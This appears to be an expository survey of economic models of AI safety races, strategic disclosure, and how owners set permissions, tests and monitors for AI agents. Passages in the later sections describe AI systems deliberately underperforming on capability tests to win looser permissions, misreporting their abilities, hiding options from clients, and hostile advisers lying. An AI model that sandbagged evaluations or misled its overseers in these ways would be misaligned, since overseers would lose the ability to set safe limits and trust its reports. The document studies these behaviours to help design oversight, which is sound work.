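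Jervis thinks the problem is worse when leaders do not understand it. If they assume that others can see their peaceful intentions, they take any objection to their own weapons as a sign of aggression. If they think arming costs only money, they believe they can always "play it safe" by buying more weapons. For Jervis, the main drawbacks of reacting quickly and severely to another state's arms are losing the gains from cooperation and raising the risk of needless arms races and wars.

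According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, so states that can withstand being cheated find it easier to trust, because they can wait to see what the other side does. The threshold formula gives the same result: if a reversed payment left the supplier with 1 instead of 0, it could trust up to *p* = 1/2. However, this treats *p* as fixed. If owners choose permissions that suppliers can't see, and the power to reverse payments costs between one half and 1, the share of owners that hold it also rises, from a third to a half. Suppliers then tolerate more cheating because of the protection, but still earn only 2 on average.

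Jervis also recommends breaking a large transaction into a series of small ones. Each side can then check whether the other has cooperated so far, and loses little if the other cheats. Cheating once also gains little compared with continuing to trade, though this deterrent weakens near the end of the series, when there is less future trade to lose.

People can also be too ready to see an opponent as merely frightened. Jervis argues that the British were predisposed to believe that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. Conciliation would have suited an insecure Germany, but it failed disastrously against an aggressive one.

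### When more information makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that competitors can be less safe when they know more about each other. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

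A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and the leader's capability exceeds its rival's by a publicly known amount Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the rival has to cut its own to just below *s* − Δ to win. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the rival and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

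*s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't give its rival a reason to overtake it, up to the maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, its safety level is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams are equally capable, they take no precautions.

By contrast, suppose neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both then choose the same safety level and have an equal chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *se*ε/μ. But the cut also makes the wins it would have had anyway, half of all races, more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss at *s* = μ/(2*e*), so with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, both teams choose complete safety.

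The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) and maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but in the second row, knowing a rival's capability is safer than knowing only one's own. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. As μ grows, a close race remains more likely than a race in which every team is weak, so public information becomes more dangerous than private information.

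The result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a contest that a weaker state can win by luck. A parameter *m* measures how much a small lead improves the odds. In their main illustration, public information was more dangerous than private information only when *m* was above about 6. At lower values, states that discovered a large gap competed less, and this outweighed the danger from states that discovered they were close. Not knowing one's own capability remained at least as safe as knowing it.

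Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show what can happen when a state secretly fears the worst about a rival. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, apparently hoping that the United States would give up competing. Instead, the United States built missiles rapidly after its Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. But openness also started a race. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite project he had not treated as urgent. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since the historical record does not show what would have happened with different information.

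*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between pausing and racing to build superintelligence. It suggests that certainty about the capability required might encourage a confident frontrunner to race, whereas under uncertainty neither side can be sure of winning. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Willingness to take risks only partly explained their unsafe choices, as early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind also mattered. Unsafe choices raised only the participant's own risk of a setback, so the experiment does not show how people would behave if everyone shared the danger.

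### Seeing a rival's choices in time to respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn about fixed advantages and then choose their safety level once. If competitors can also observe and respond to each other's choices, they have another reason to show restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each advance a technology until deciding to stop for good. Advancing it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In one version of the model, each firm would prefer to stop if its rival stopped too, but suspects the rival may be a "crazy type" that never will. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

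At intermediate levels of trust, a firm that can quickly detect when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, though even faster detection restores it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's later model of AI firms, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm can slow down, pause or speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and the firms risk disaster only if the leader's capability gets ahead of safety research. Two firms can keep each other to a safe pace if each will start racing once it sees the other race.

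A firm may develop capabilities internally before anyone outside can see them. If they stay hidden for a time *L*, the firm can race undetected and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. For example, if *g* is one half and capabilities stay hidden for a year, the lead equals six months of development at full speed.

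When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, even if each would quickly detect the other racing. When the risk is high, they can sustain it regardless of the delay in detection. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. A firm that keeps to the safe pace because it has seen no sign of a race would discover that its rival was secretly racing only after the rival had gained its lead.

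## When does it pay to hide options, and when to disclose them?

A firm racing its competitors gets its lead from secrecy, but an owner seeking work for its AI agent usually wants clients to know how good the agent is. Whether the owner benefits from disclosing this depends on what it can prove and on what clients conclude if it stays silent.

### Why silence can give an owner away

Suppose an owner offers a client an AI agent that may be weak, middling or strong. The agent's work would be worth 20, 40 or 90 to the client, who thinks each value equally likely and pays whatever it expects the work to be worth. The owner can prove its agent's value for free but cannot fake the proof.

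If all owners stayed silent, the client would pay the average, 50. The owner of a strong agent can do better by proving its value and getting 90. The client then knows that a silent owner's agent is either middling or weak, so it pays only the average of those two, 30. The owner of a middling agent can now do better by proving its value too, and getting 40. Only the owners of weak agents stay silent, and they get 20, the same as if they had told the truth.

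Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may state a minimum but may not lie. If the seller states "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The argument holds without competition, since even a monopolist does best to tell buyers everything.

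Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them. The buyer assumes that any data the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best strategy is therefore to disclose all the data.

These results hold only if proof is free and buyers know that the seller has it. Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can tell when information is missing. The claim must be specific enough for an outsider to check. An owner could prove that its agent completed 940 of 1,000 test bookings, but not that it is the best travel agent in the world.

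### When silence is safe

If proof is expensive, some owners earn more by staying silent. Suppose an independent test costs 30. The owner of a strong agent still pays for the test and has 60 left. The owner of a middling agent would have only 10 left, less than the 20 they would get without the test even if the client assumed the worst. They stay silent, as do the owners of weak agents, and the client pays both kinds of owner 30.

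Silence can also be safe if some owners have no proof to give. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to disclose.

Suppose half the owners of each kind of agent have no proof, perhaps because their agents are too new to have been tested. If only the owners of strong agents disclose, the silent group contains all the weak agents, all the middling ones and half the strong ones. Their average value is (20 + 40 + 45)/2.5 = 42. The owner of a middling agent would get only 40 by proving its value, and so hides the proof.

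| Value of the agent's work | Owner gets, if proof is free | Owner gets, if proof costs 30 | Owner gets, if half have no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 60 | 90 with proof, 42 without |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 42 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 42 |

Owners who have strong agents but cannot prove it lose the most. Owners of middling agents hide their proof only if at least 40% of owners have no proof. If the share is lower, they disclose it, although owners of weak agents still gain a little from the client's doubt.

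### Proving that an option exists, or that it does not

An owner can prove that its agent has an option by having the agent use it, for example by booking a flight in front of a client. But no demonstration can prove that an agent lacks an option, so a long record of paid orders does not rule out a reversal.

Unravelling therefore works only when counterparties want agents with many options. An agent with more options can give every demonstration that an agent with fewer can give, and some others as well, so owners can use demonstrations to prove that an agent has many options but not that it has few.

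An owner in the custom-order example has this second problem if its agent cannot reverse payments. The owner can show that the agent is able to pay, but so can the owner of an agent that can reverse payments. Even if the supplier assumes the worst when an owner stays silent, the truth does not come out, because the owner of a harmless agent cannot prove that it is harmless. The supplier then sells only stock goods, and both sides get 2 instead of 3.

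Milgrom's condition suggests one solution. If the supplier knows that the payment service keeps a complete list of the powers attached to each account, it can ask to see the whole list. If reversal isn't listed, that is evidence that the agent lacks the power, and a refusal to show the list is suspicious. This works only if the supplier trusts the payment service and the agent has no other account.

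Grossman offers another solution for qualities that are too hard to describe or check. A car buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Similarly, a supplier can see when an agent reverses a payment. If the owner guarantees the supplier 3 when this happens, reversing leaves the agent with 4 − 3 = 1, compared with 3 for paying. The supplier gets 3 in either case and no longer needs to know whether the agent can reverse payments. But the guarantee is only useful if the supplier can collect on it, and an owner willing to reverse a payment might also refuse to honour a guarantee.

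When only some harmless owners can prove that their agents cannot reverse payments, the other harmless owners may be worse off. Suppose 30 of every 100 agents can reverse payments. This is below the supplier's limit of one third, so the supplier makes custom goods in advance for all of them. A payment service then starts certifying accounts that do not allow reversals, and half of the 70 harmless owners show the supplier a certificate. Of the 65 agents without one, 30 (46%) can reverse payments, so the supplier stops making custom goods in advance for all 65. The uncertified harmless agents would lose this trade once more than 10 harmless owners showed certificates.

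### When the other side sets the terms

An owner may want to hide even good qualities from someone who can use the information to set a worse price. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) considers a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to them before a monopolist sets the price. If the buyer reveals the exact value, the monopolist charges that much and the buyer gains nothing. Unravelling, in which every buyer ends up disclosing, can therefore fail even though every buyer can prove their value for free.

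Suppose an AI purchasing agent has a spending limit of 12, 20 or 30, with each equally likely, and the limit matches what the product is worth to its owner. The seller has no costs. If no agent reveals its limit, the seller charges 20 and sells to two agents in three, earning 13.3 per agent on average. Charging 12 would earn 12, and charging 30 would earn 10. At a price of 20, an agent with a limit of 30 saves its owner 10, but an agent with a limit of 12 cannot buy.

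If agents with a limit of 12 prove it, the seller can charge them 12 and everyone else 20. The seller earns more and no owner loses. But in another equilibrium, the seller assumes that any silent agent can spend 30. All the agents may then reveal their limits, and each pays as much as it is allowed to. Ali and colleagues show that voluntary disclosure can lead to a very wide range of outcomes, some better for the buyer than full disclosure and some worse than no disclosure. So an owner can't tell whether to reveal a spending limit without knowing how the seller will interpret silence.

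A client that hires an AI agent often sets the terms. If the client knows that a job costs the agent's owner 25, it can offer 25 and keep the rest of the job's value. This gives the owner a reason to make the agent look less efficient, much as a developer may want its system to do badly on a test if the results determine the system's permissions.

### When the client thinks it knows every option

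Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study how much an agent can gain if the client never suspects that it is hiding anything. Their model has three stages:

1. The agent knows its true set of actions, *F*, and chooses a set *A* to disclose.
2. The client takes *A* to be complete and accurate. It offers the contract that would earn it the most if this were true. No payment may be negative.
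3. The agent takes the action in *A* that the client expects, so the client sees nothing to correct its mistake.

As in Carroll's model, the agent here represents the AI system and its owner together. The owner does not have to give the client a list of the agent's available actions. Deng and Li imagine a client that infers them from a long series of jobs, while the agent behaves throughout as if *A* were all it had. For example, a software developer might hide a faster way of working while a client decides what a project should cost. The agent must be able to produce the results it discloses, because the client can observe results over time.

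The earlier job earns 100 and costs the owner 25, so the most the two sides can share after costs, the best attainable surplus, is 75. A client that knew all this would keep all 75.

If the client can't check costs, the owner can take the 75 instead. It discloses only the options of doing nothing and doing the job at a claimed cost of 100. The client believes it must pay 100 to get the job done, so it expects to earn 0 whether or not it hires the agent. Deng and Li assume that a client with equally good choices picks the one that is better for the agent, so the client pays 100, and the owner spends 25 and keeps 75. The result barely depends on this assumption. If the owner claimed a cost of 99, the client would earn 1 by hiring the agent and strictly prefer to do so, and the owner would still keep 74.

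### When the client can check costs

In Deng and Li's second case, the client can audit costs but can't make payment depend on them. The owner may now disclose an action only if it will incur the stated cost. It can still hide cheap methods, and it can raise its costs by wasting money, for instance by running a more expensive AI model than the job needs.

Raising the cost of the job to 100 no longer helps, because the owner would have to spend the 100 it received. If the owner disclosed only one way of doing the job, the client would pay just enough to cover its cost. To make a profit, the owner also has to disclose easier, less productive ways of doing it, so that the client must pay enough to make the agent prefer the full job. The more the cost appears to rise with output, the larger the share the client has to offer.

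But the client might settle for less output, so the owner has to leave the client at least as well off with the full job as with any smaller version. This limits the owner's profit.

In our example, the agent could do the job only some of the time. Doing it half the time would earn 50 on average and cost 12.5. Deng and Li's formulas give the following disclosure as one of the best for the owner:

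| Average output | Lowest true cost | Disclosed cost | Share the client must offer | Owner's profit | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 25% | 0 | 27.6 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 45% | 8.5 | 27.6 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 27.8 | 63% | 19.7 | 27.6 |
| 100 | 25 | 44.8 | 72% | 27.6 | 27.6 |

The owner discloses the true cost of the smallest versions and inflates the cost of larger versions by increasing amounts. The client would keep 27.6 from any row of the table, so we again assume that it picks the best row for the agent, which is the full job, and pays 72.4. The owner actually spends 44.8, of which 19.8 is wasted, and keeps 27.6. Together, the two sides get about 55 of the possible 75.

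The owner's profit of 27.6 is 75/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. Deng and Li prove that an agent can always secure at least 1/*e* (about 37%) of the best attainable surplus, and that it cannot get more in cases like this one.

The client has no fixed guarantee of this kind. What it can count on depends on *L*, the largest average output of any of the agent's basic methods divided by the smallest. (Doing nothing and mixtures of methods do not count.) If payment is a fixed share of output, the client gets at least

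(1/*e* − 1/*e*²)/(1 + ln *L*)

of the best attainable surplus. This is 23% when *L* = 1, 7% when *L* = 10 and 3% when *L* = 1,000. For large *L*, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/log *L*.

Deng and Li use an example to show why a wide range of methods can be bad for the client. The agent can produce a small amount for free, and each doubling of output adds the same amount to the surplus. The owner needs to leave the client only what the method with the smallest output would have earned, so it keeps everything the doublings add. If the method with the largest output produces 1,000 times as much as the one with the smallest, the client gets about 13% of the surplus.

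When payment is a fixed share, the client never does better under the agent's best disclosure than it would if it knew all the agent's actions, but the two sides' combined payoff may be higher. Suppose the agent in our example can also do a rough version of the job, which earns 60 and costs nothing. A client that knew this would pay nothing and keep the 60, because getting the full job would mean offering 62.5% and keeping only 37.5. The owner does better to hide how much the agent can produce for free. With the best disclosure, the agent does the full job and each side gets about 36.8, or 73.6 in total. Compared with full knowledge, the client loses 23.2 and the owner gains 36.8.

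### How realistic is such a trusting client?

Deng and Li's client never suspects that the agent is hiding something, while Grossman's buyer always assumes the worst. Most clients are probably somewhere in between. Deng and Li defend their assumption by noting that most methods for learning contracts from experience assume either a new agent in every round or one that cares only about the current round. A company that used one of these methods to set its offers from records of past jobs might be almost as trusting as the client in their model, at least until someone reviewed the results.

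The case with uncheckable costs is less plausible, because a client that earns nothing from a job worth 100 has an obvious reason to investigate. The client can also compare offers. If another provider would leave it with 40, the owner cannot charge more than 60, and the owner's profit falls from 75 to 35. Nor does the client need to guess what the agent is hiding in order to protect itself. With the same numbers, Carroll's client secures 25 by allowing for unknown actions, provided it knows the true cost.

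The model also leaves out what it costs the owner to mislead the client. To look inefficient, an agent may have to turn down profitable work or do it badly for months. This is worthwhile only if the owner expects enough later business from the client, and a rival might win the client in the meantime.

### Rewarding an agent for revealing its options

A client that suspects an agent is hiding options can try to make it worthwhile for the agent to reveal them. In *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026), Gan and Li study a client that commits in advance to how it will respond to anything the agent reveals. The agent cannot invent options, but it can withhold them, and then nobody can use them. Once the agent reveals an option, the client knows what each side would get from it and decides whether to use it.

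Suppose an owner charges by the hour, and some agents can automate the work. (The numbers are an illustration of Gan and Li's model.)

| Client's choice | Owner gets | Client gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hire nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary work | 4 | 4 |
| Automate only the routine parts | 3 | 9 |
| Automate everything | 1 | 10 |

If the client always chose what was best for itself, it would automate everything whenever it could. The owner would therefore hide the ability to automate, and each side would get 4.

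Even a client that knew the agent could automate the work would need the owner's cooperation. To get it, the client could threaten to hire nobody unless the owner revealed the option. Gan and Li call this a "shoot-the-agent" mechanism. The owner would reveal the option and accept 1, because refusing would leave it with 0.

If only half the agents can automate, the same threat would also turn away owners that have nothing to reveal. The client can instead promise every owner an average payoff of 3. If an owner reveals that its agent can automate, the client automates only the routine parts. If an owner reveals nothing, the client hires its agent with probability three quarters. Either way the owner gets 3 on average, so owners lose nothing by revealing the option. The client gets 9 from agents that can automate and 3 from the rest, or 6 on average, compared with 4 if owners concealed the option.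 Promising owners only 1 would give the client 5.5, because it would rarely hire the agents that can't automate.

Gan and Li prove a general version of this for agents that can be ranked so that each has all the options of those below it and possibly more. Over some ranges of capability, the client should use the disclosed options as it would if it had always known about them. Over the others, it should give the agent the same payoff however much the agent reveals. This constant payoff is needed where the client's preferred use of a larger set of options would make the agent worse off.

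Owners do not necessarily get higher payoffs when agents become more capable. In the automation example, the client should promise 4 if fewer than one sixth of agents can automate, but only 1 if more than two thirds can. If the client presses owners to reveal automation, it loses ordinary work, which is too great a loss when automation is rare but acceptable when it is common.

The same approach applies when the hidden option is a better test. Suppose 30% of the AI systems that developers submit to a client are adequate. A developer with an 80% accurate test gets a positive result 38% of the time, counting false positives. With a perfect test, it would get one only 30% of the time, so it has a reason to conceal the perfect test. The client can remove this reason by promising to approve 38% of systems with either test. If a developer then reveals a perfect test, the client approves 38 of every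 100 systems, made up of the 30 adequate ones and 8 inadequate ones. It makes the right decision 92% of the time, compared with 80% if the developer had concealed the test. But the client must approve systems it knows are inadequate, which would be hard to justify if they were dangerous.

Such promises work only if owners believe them. Once an owner has revealed that its agent can automate the work, the client could gain 1 by automating everything, and an owner that expects this will not reveal it. The approach also works only if the client controls whether the agent uses the option. It cannot help the supplier in the custom-order example, because an agent that can reverse payments can do so without the supplier's approval.

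## How should permissions be set when capability is unknown?

An owner usually has to decide what its AI agent may do before knowing everything the agent can do or which situations it will meet. The custom-order example treated the agent and its owner as a single player. Here their goals may differ, so the owner also has to protect itself against the agent.

### Choosing a set of permitted actions

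Economists call this problem delegation. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) traces the standard model to work by Holmström in 1984. In that model, a principal chooses a set of permitted actions and a better-informed agent picks one. For example, a firm's owner may let a manager choose investments because the manager knows more about local demand. The principal makes no payments, so it can influence the agent only by forbidding actions. Forbidding an action stops the agent from using it for its own ends, but also from using it when that would be best for the principal.

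Sometimes only the agent knows which options exist. McGovern and colleagues cite 2023 work by Guo and Shmaya on a principal that does not know which projects are available to the agent and tries to limit its regret. Suppose an AI agent can always carry out an adequate project, worth 5 to its owner, and sometimes a better one, worth 8. The agent prefers the adequate project, perhaps because its training rewarded finishing quickly. If the owner permits both, the owner gets 5. If the owner forbids the adequate project, the owner gets 8 when the better one is available and 0 when it isn't.

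Forbidding the adequate project raises the owner's average payoff only if the better project is available more than five eighths of the time. Minimax regret favours permitting both, because the owner's largest regret is 3 if it permits both and 5 if it forbids the adequate project.

### Honest reports and obedient actions

An owner can learn about its agent before setting permissions, for instance by testing it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), studies how an owner should use what it learns when the agent may behave strategically in the test.

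In their model, an AI system's type has four parts: the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the information it will receive before acting. The owner knows none of these for certain and commits in advance to a rule that sets rewards for the system's later actions based on what it reports. A reward of minus infinity forbids an action, so permissions are a special case of rewards. The system then reports a type, receives a recommended plan, learns something about the situation, and acts.

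Bergemann and colleagues count as a report any behaviour that the owner can take into account before deployment, including test scores, interviews, requests for approval and conduct during a trial period. They assume that a more capable system can present itself as less capable, but not the reverse. For example, a system that can place orders of up to £8,000 can stop at £5,000 in a test, but one that can manage only £5,000 can't place an £8,000 order to appear more capable.

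Because the system acts after it reports, the owner needs both honesty and obedience. The owner has to check that the system would not gain by misreporting and ignoring the plan together, as well as by doing either alone. For example, to get looser permissions, the system might understate its ability and then use those permissions for something the owner did not intend.

The paper's revelation principle simplifies the search for a good rule. Whatever an owner can achieve in equilibrium with any scheme of tests, messages and rewards, it can also achieve with one in which the system reports its type truthfully and follows the recommended plan. To build such a scheme from any other, the owner asks the system for its type and recommends what that type would have done in the original. If the system could gain by lying or disobeying in the new scheme, it could have gained by the same behaviour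 in the original, because a more capable system can send every message that a less capable one can. An analyst therefore needs to consider only schemes that make honesty worthwhile, though the principle does not imply that AI systems are honest.

Permissions are most useful when the owner can see what the system does but not whether that action suits the situation. If the owner observes both the action and the situation exactly, it can reward each combination separately and get precisely the behaviour it wants. If it observes neither, rewards are useless.

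### A cap on spending

Bergemann and colleagues apply the theory to a system whose actions lie on a line. The system could be a purchasing agent that decides what share of a monthly budget to spend, though the numbers could also measure access to tools. The best share for the owner is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees θ, but the owner does not. If the agent spends *a*, the owner loses (*a* − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones.

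The agent prefers to spend θ + *b*, where its bias *b* is between 0 and ½. It cannot spend more than its capability limit, *c*. The owner can set a cap, and the agent then spends the smallest of θ + *b*, *c* and the cap.

The cap matters only when the agent wants to exceed it, and the agent then spends exactly the capped amount. It spends *b* too much at the lowest θ for which this happens and 1 − cap too little at the highest, θ = 1. All values of θ in between are equally likely, so the errors balance when *b* = 1 − cap. The best cap is therefore 1 − *b*, or *c* if *c* is smaller, because a cap above *c* would only permit amounts the agent cannot spend.

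For any cap that is at least *b* and no higher than *c*, the owner's average loss is

cap × *b*² + (1 − cap)³/3 − 2*b*³/3.

An owner without the agent would always spend 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. An agent with bias *b* and no cap or capability limit causes an average loss of *b*², so it is worth using only if *b* is below about 0.29. With the best cap, a fully capable agent is worth using at any bias below 0.5. At 0.5, the cap forces it to spend 0.5 every time, as the owner would alone.

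*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that delegating particular kinds of task can be rational even when the AI system's values differ moderately from the owner's, provided that its better knowledge or wider reach brings large enough gains. Delegating every kind of task, however, requires near-perfect alignment.

The cap of 1 − *b* relies on every value of θ being equally likely. McGovern and colleagues study a principal that knows the agent's preferences but has no probabilities for θ and wants the best worst-case result. When the agent always wants more than the principal does, the best rule has up to three parts. If the agent reports a low θ, it gets the action it prefers. If it reports a middling θ, the principal draws the action at random, using a different lottery for each report. All high reports lead to the same lottery. Because the agent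 dislikes randomness, the principal can discourage exaggeration without payments by attaching more randomness to some reports. The principal dislikes randomness too, so it uses it only where the extra control outweighs this drawback.

### When a test can determine the cap

Suppose the owner knows how bias varies with capability but not how capable its system is, and plans to test the system before setting the cap. A system in this model never prefers a tighter cap, so a capable system would deliberately score lower if that led to a looser cap. The owner can therefore rely only on caps that stay the same or loosen as demonstrated capability rises.

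Take two equally likely systems. The first has *c* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, and the second has *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. Their ideal caps are 0.8 and 0.5. If the owner offers these caps, the second system can demonstrate only 0.8 and receive the cap meant for the first. (The calculations here are illustrations, since Bergemann and colleagues use a continuous range of capabilities.)

| Owner's rule | Cap for the first system | Cap for the second system | Loss from the first | Loss from the second | Average loss |
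|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal caps, if the owner could see capability | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| Ideal caps, based on a test | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.119 | 0.065 |
| One cap for both, no test | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.021 | 0.092 | 0.057 |
| No cap | None | None | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.088 |

The owner does worse by trusting the test than by ignoring it and capping both systems at 0.64. No rule based on the test does better than this single cap, because the owner wants to give the second system a lower cap than the first but cannot make it accept one.

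If one system has *c* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, and another has *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, their ideal caps are 0.6 and 0.9. The stronger system would do worse by pretending to be weak, because it would get the lower cap, and the weaker system cannot pass the harder test. The owner can therefore offer both caps and get the same result as if it could observe capability directly.

In this example, though, a single cap of 0.9 would work just as well, because the weaker system cannot spend more than 0.6 whatever its permission. The test becomes useful if the weaker system can do more than the owner wants. If it had *c* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, its ideal cap would still be 0.6, but a cap of 0.9 would let it spend up to 0.8. If the systems are equally likely, separate caps then give an average loss of 0.042, compared with 0.047 for the best single cap.

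Bergemann and colleagues prove both halves of this result in general. Testing gives the owner the same payoff as full information if bias falls as capability rises, but adds nothing to the best single cap if bias rises with capability. When bias is highest among systems of intermediate capability, the owner should give a range of them the same cap and loosen it only for systems that prove they are more capable than those in that range. Bergemann and colleagues consider only rules that set an upper limit, and they note that more complicated sets of permitted actions can sometimes do slightly better.

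Several leading AI developers already make deployment depend on capability tests and require stricter safeguards for more capable systems. This is sensible if capability itself is dangerous, but a strategic system could exploit such a rule if a lower score brought wider access. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that an advanced AI system may deliberately underperform in an evaluation to hide what it can do. This risk would no longer constrain how permissions are capped if evaluators could measure capability without relying on the system's cooperation.

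The owner also needs to know whether bias rises or falls with capability. Bergemann and colleagues take this relationship as given and analyse both cases. An owner that wrongly assumes more capable systems are less biased would give the widest permissions to the systems it should restrict most.

### When the bias is unknown

A capability test doesn't help if the owner already knows that the system can do everything and is unsure only about its bias. Any system could then imitate any other, and Bergemann and colleagues show that one cap is at least as good as any menu of permissions. As long as this cap is no lower than any possible bias, it equals

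1 − √(average of *b*²).

The average of *b*² rises with both the average bias and the owner's uncertainty about the bias, so an increase in either justifies a tighter cap. A system with a known bias of 0.3 should get a cap of 0.7. If the bias is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is still 0.3, but the cap drops to 0.64.

An owner who sets a cap may do better when the system's bias is uncertain than when it is known. With the best cap, the average loss is 0.0747 for a known bias of 0.4 and 0.0726 for a bias equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. The cap limits the damage if the bias is high, and the owner still benefits if it is low. Without a cap, uncertainty about bias always increases the average loss. Even with the best cap, uncertainty helps only when the average bias is fairly large. At an average of 0.3, the same amount of uncertainty would make the owner worse off.

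### Letting another AI system set the limits

An owner may have a second AI system supervise the first, as Anthropic did when it appointed a chief executive for its shop. Bergemann and colleagues study a monitor that cannot do the work itself but can see the acting system's bias. The monitor may also be biased.

The paper compares three powers that the owner could give the monitor. The monitor could approve or reject the acting system, with a fixed action of 0.5 used if it rejects. It could choose which actions to permit. Or it could set rewards, which can cancel a known bias completely. For example, if the acting system wants to spend *b* too much, a penalty of 2*b* for each unit it spends makes spending θ its best choice.

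Each step gives the monitor more control, but the monitor uses it to get the result that it prefers. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the acting system's bias is either 0 or 0.3. The paper's formulas give these average losses for the owner:

| Monitor's power | Loss if the acting system is unbiased | Loss if its bias is 0.3 | Best when the chance of bias is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 | Below 9% |
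| Choose the permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 | Between 9% and 12% |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 | Above 12% |

A monitor that sets rewards always makes the acting system spend 0.1 too much, even if that system would have acted perfectly on its own. The monitor is worth using only if the acting system is likely enough to be biased.

Bergemann and colleagues also design a list of reward schedules that removes the monitor's influence, even when the owner knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. If the monitor misstates the acting system's bias, the schedule it picks will sometimes give that system an incentive to take an extreme action. The monitor would lose more from this than it could gain, so it reports the bias truthfully and the acting system chooses θ. The design assumes that the monitor sees the acting system's bias perfectly, and an honest mistake would trigger the same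 extreme actions.

### What to share with an AI that may be hostile

An owner can also limit an AI system's influence by restricting what it sees. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who asks an AI for medical advice without knowing whether its goal is to help or harm. The AI only advises, and the designer decides whom to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0.

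The designer knows what share of patients need treatment. The designer gives the AI another attribute, such as the timing of each patient's symptoms, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. A hostile AI can lie, but the designer would detect any answer that doesn't fit the known share.

Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the designer is willing to treat at most 10% wrongly. The designer should give the AI only attributes that single out no more than 10% of patients. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat the other 90%, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which would be 45% of all patients, more than the 30% known to need it.

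An attribute that singles out 10% of patients leads the designer to treat 10% correctly in the best case and 10% wrongly in the worst case. Gains and losses grow at the same rate up to 30%. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore share nothing, and one who gives it less than half should share an attribute that singles out the full 30%.

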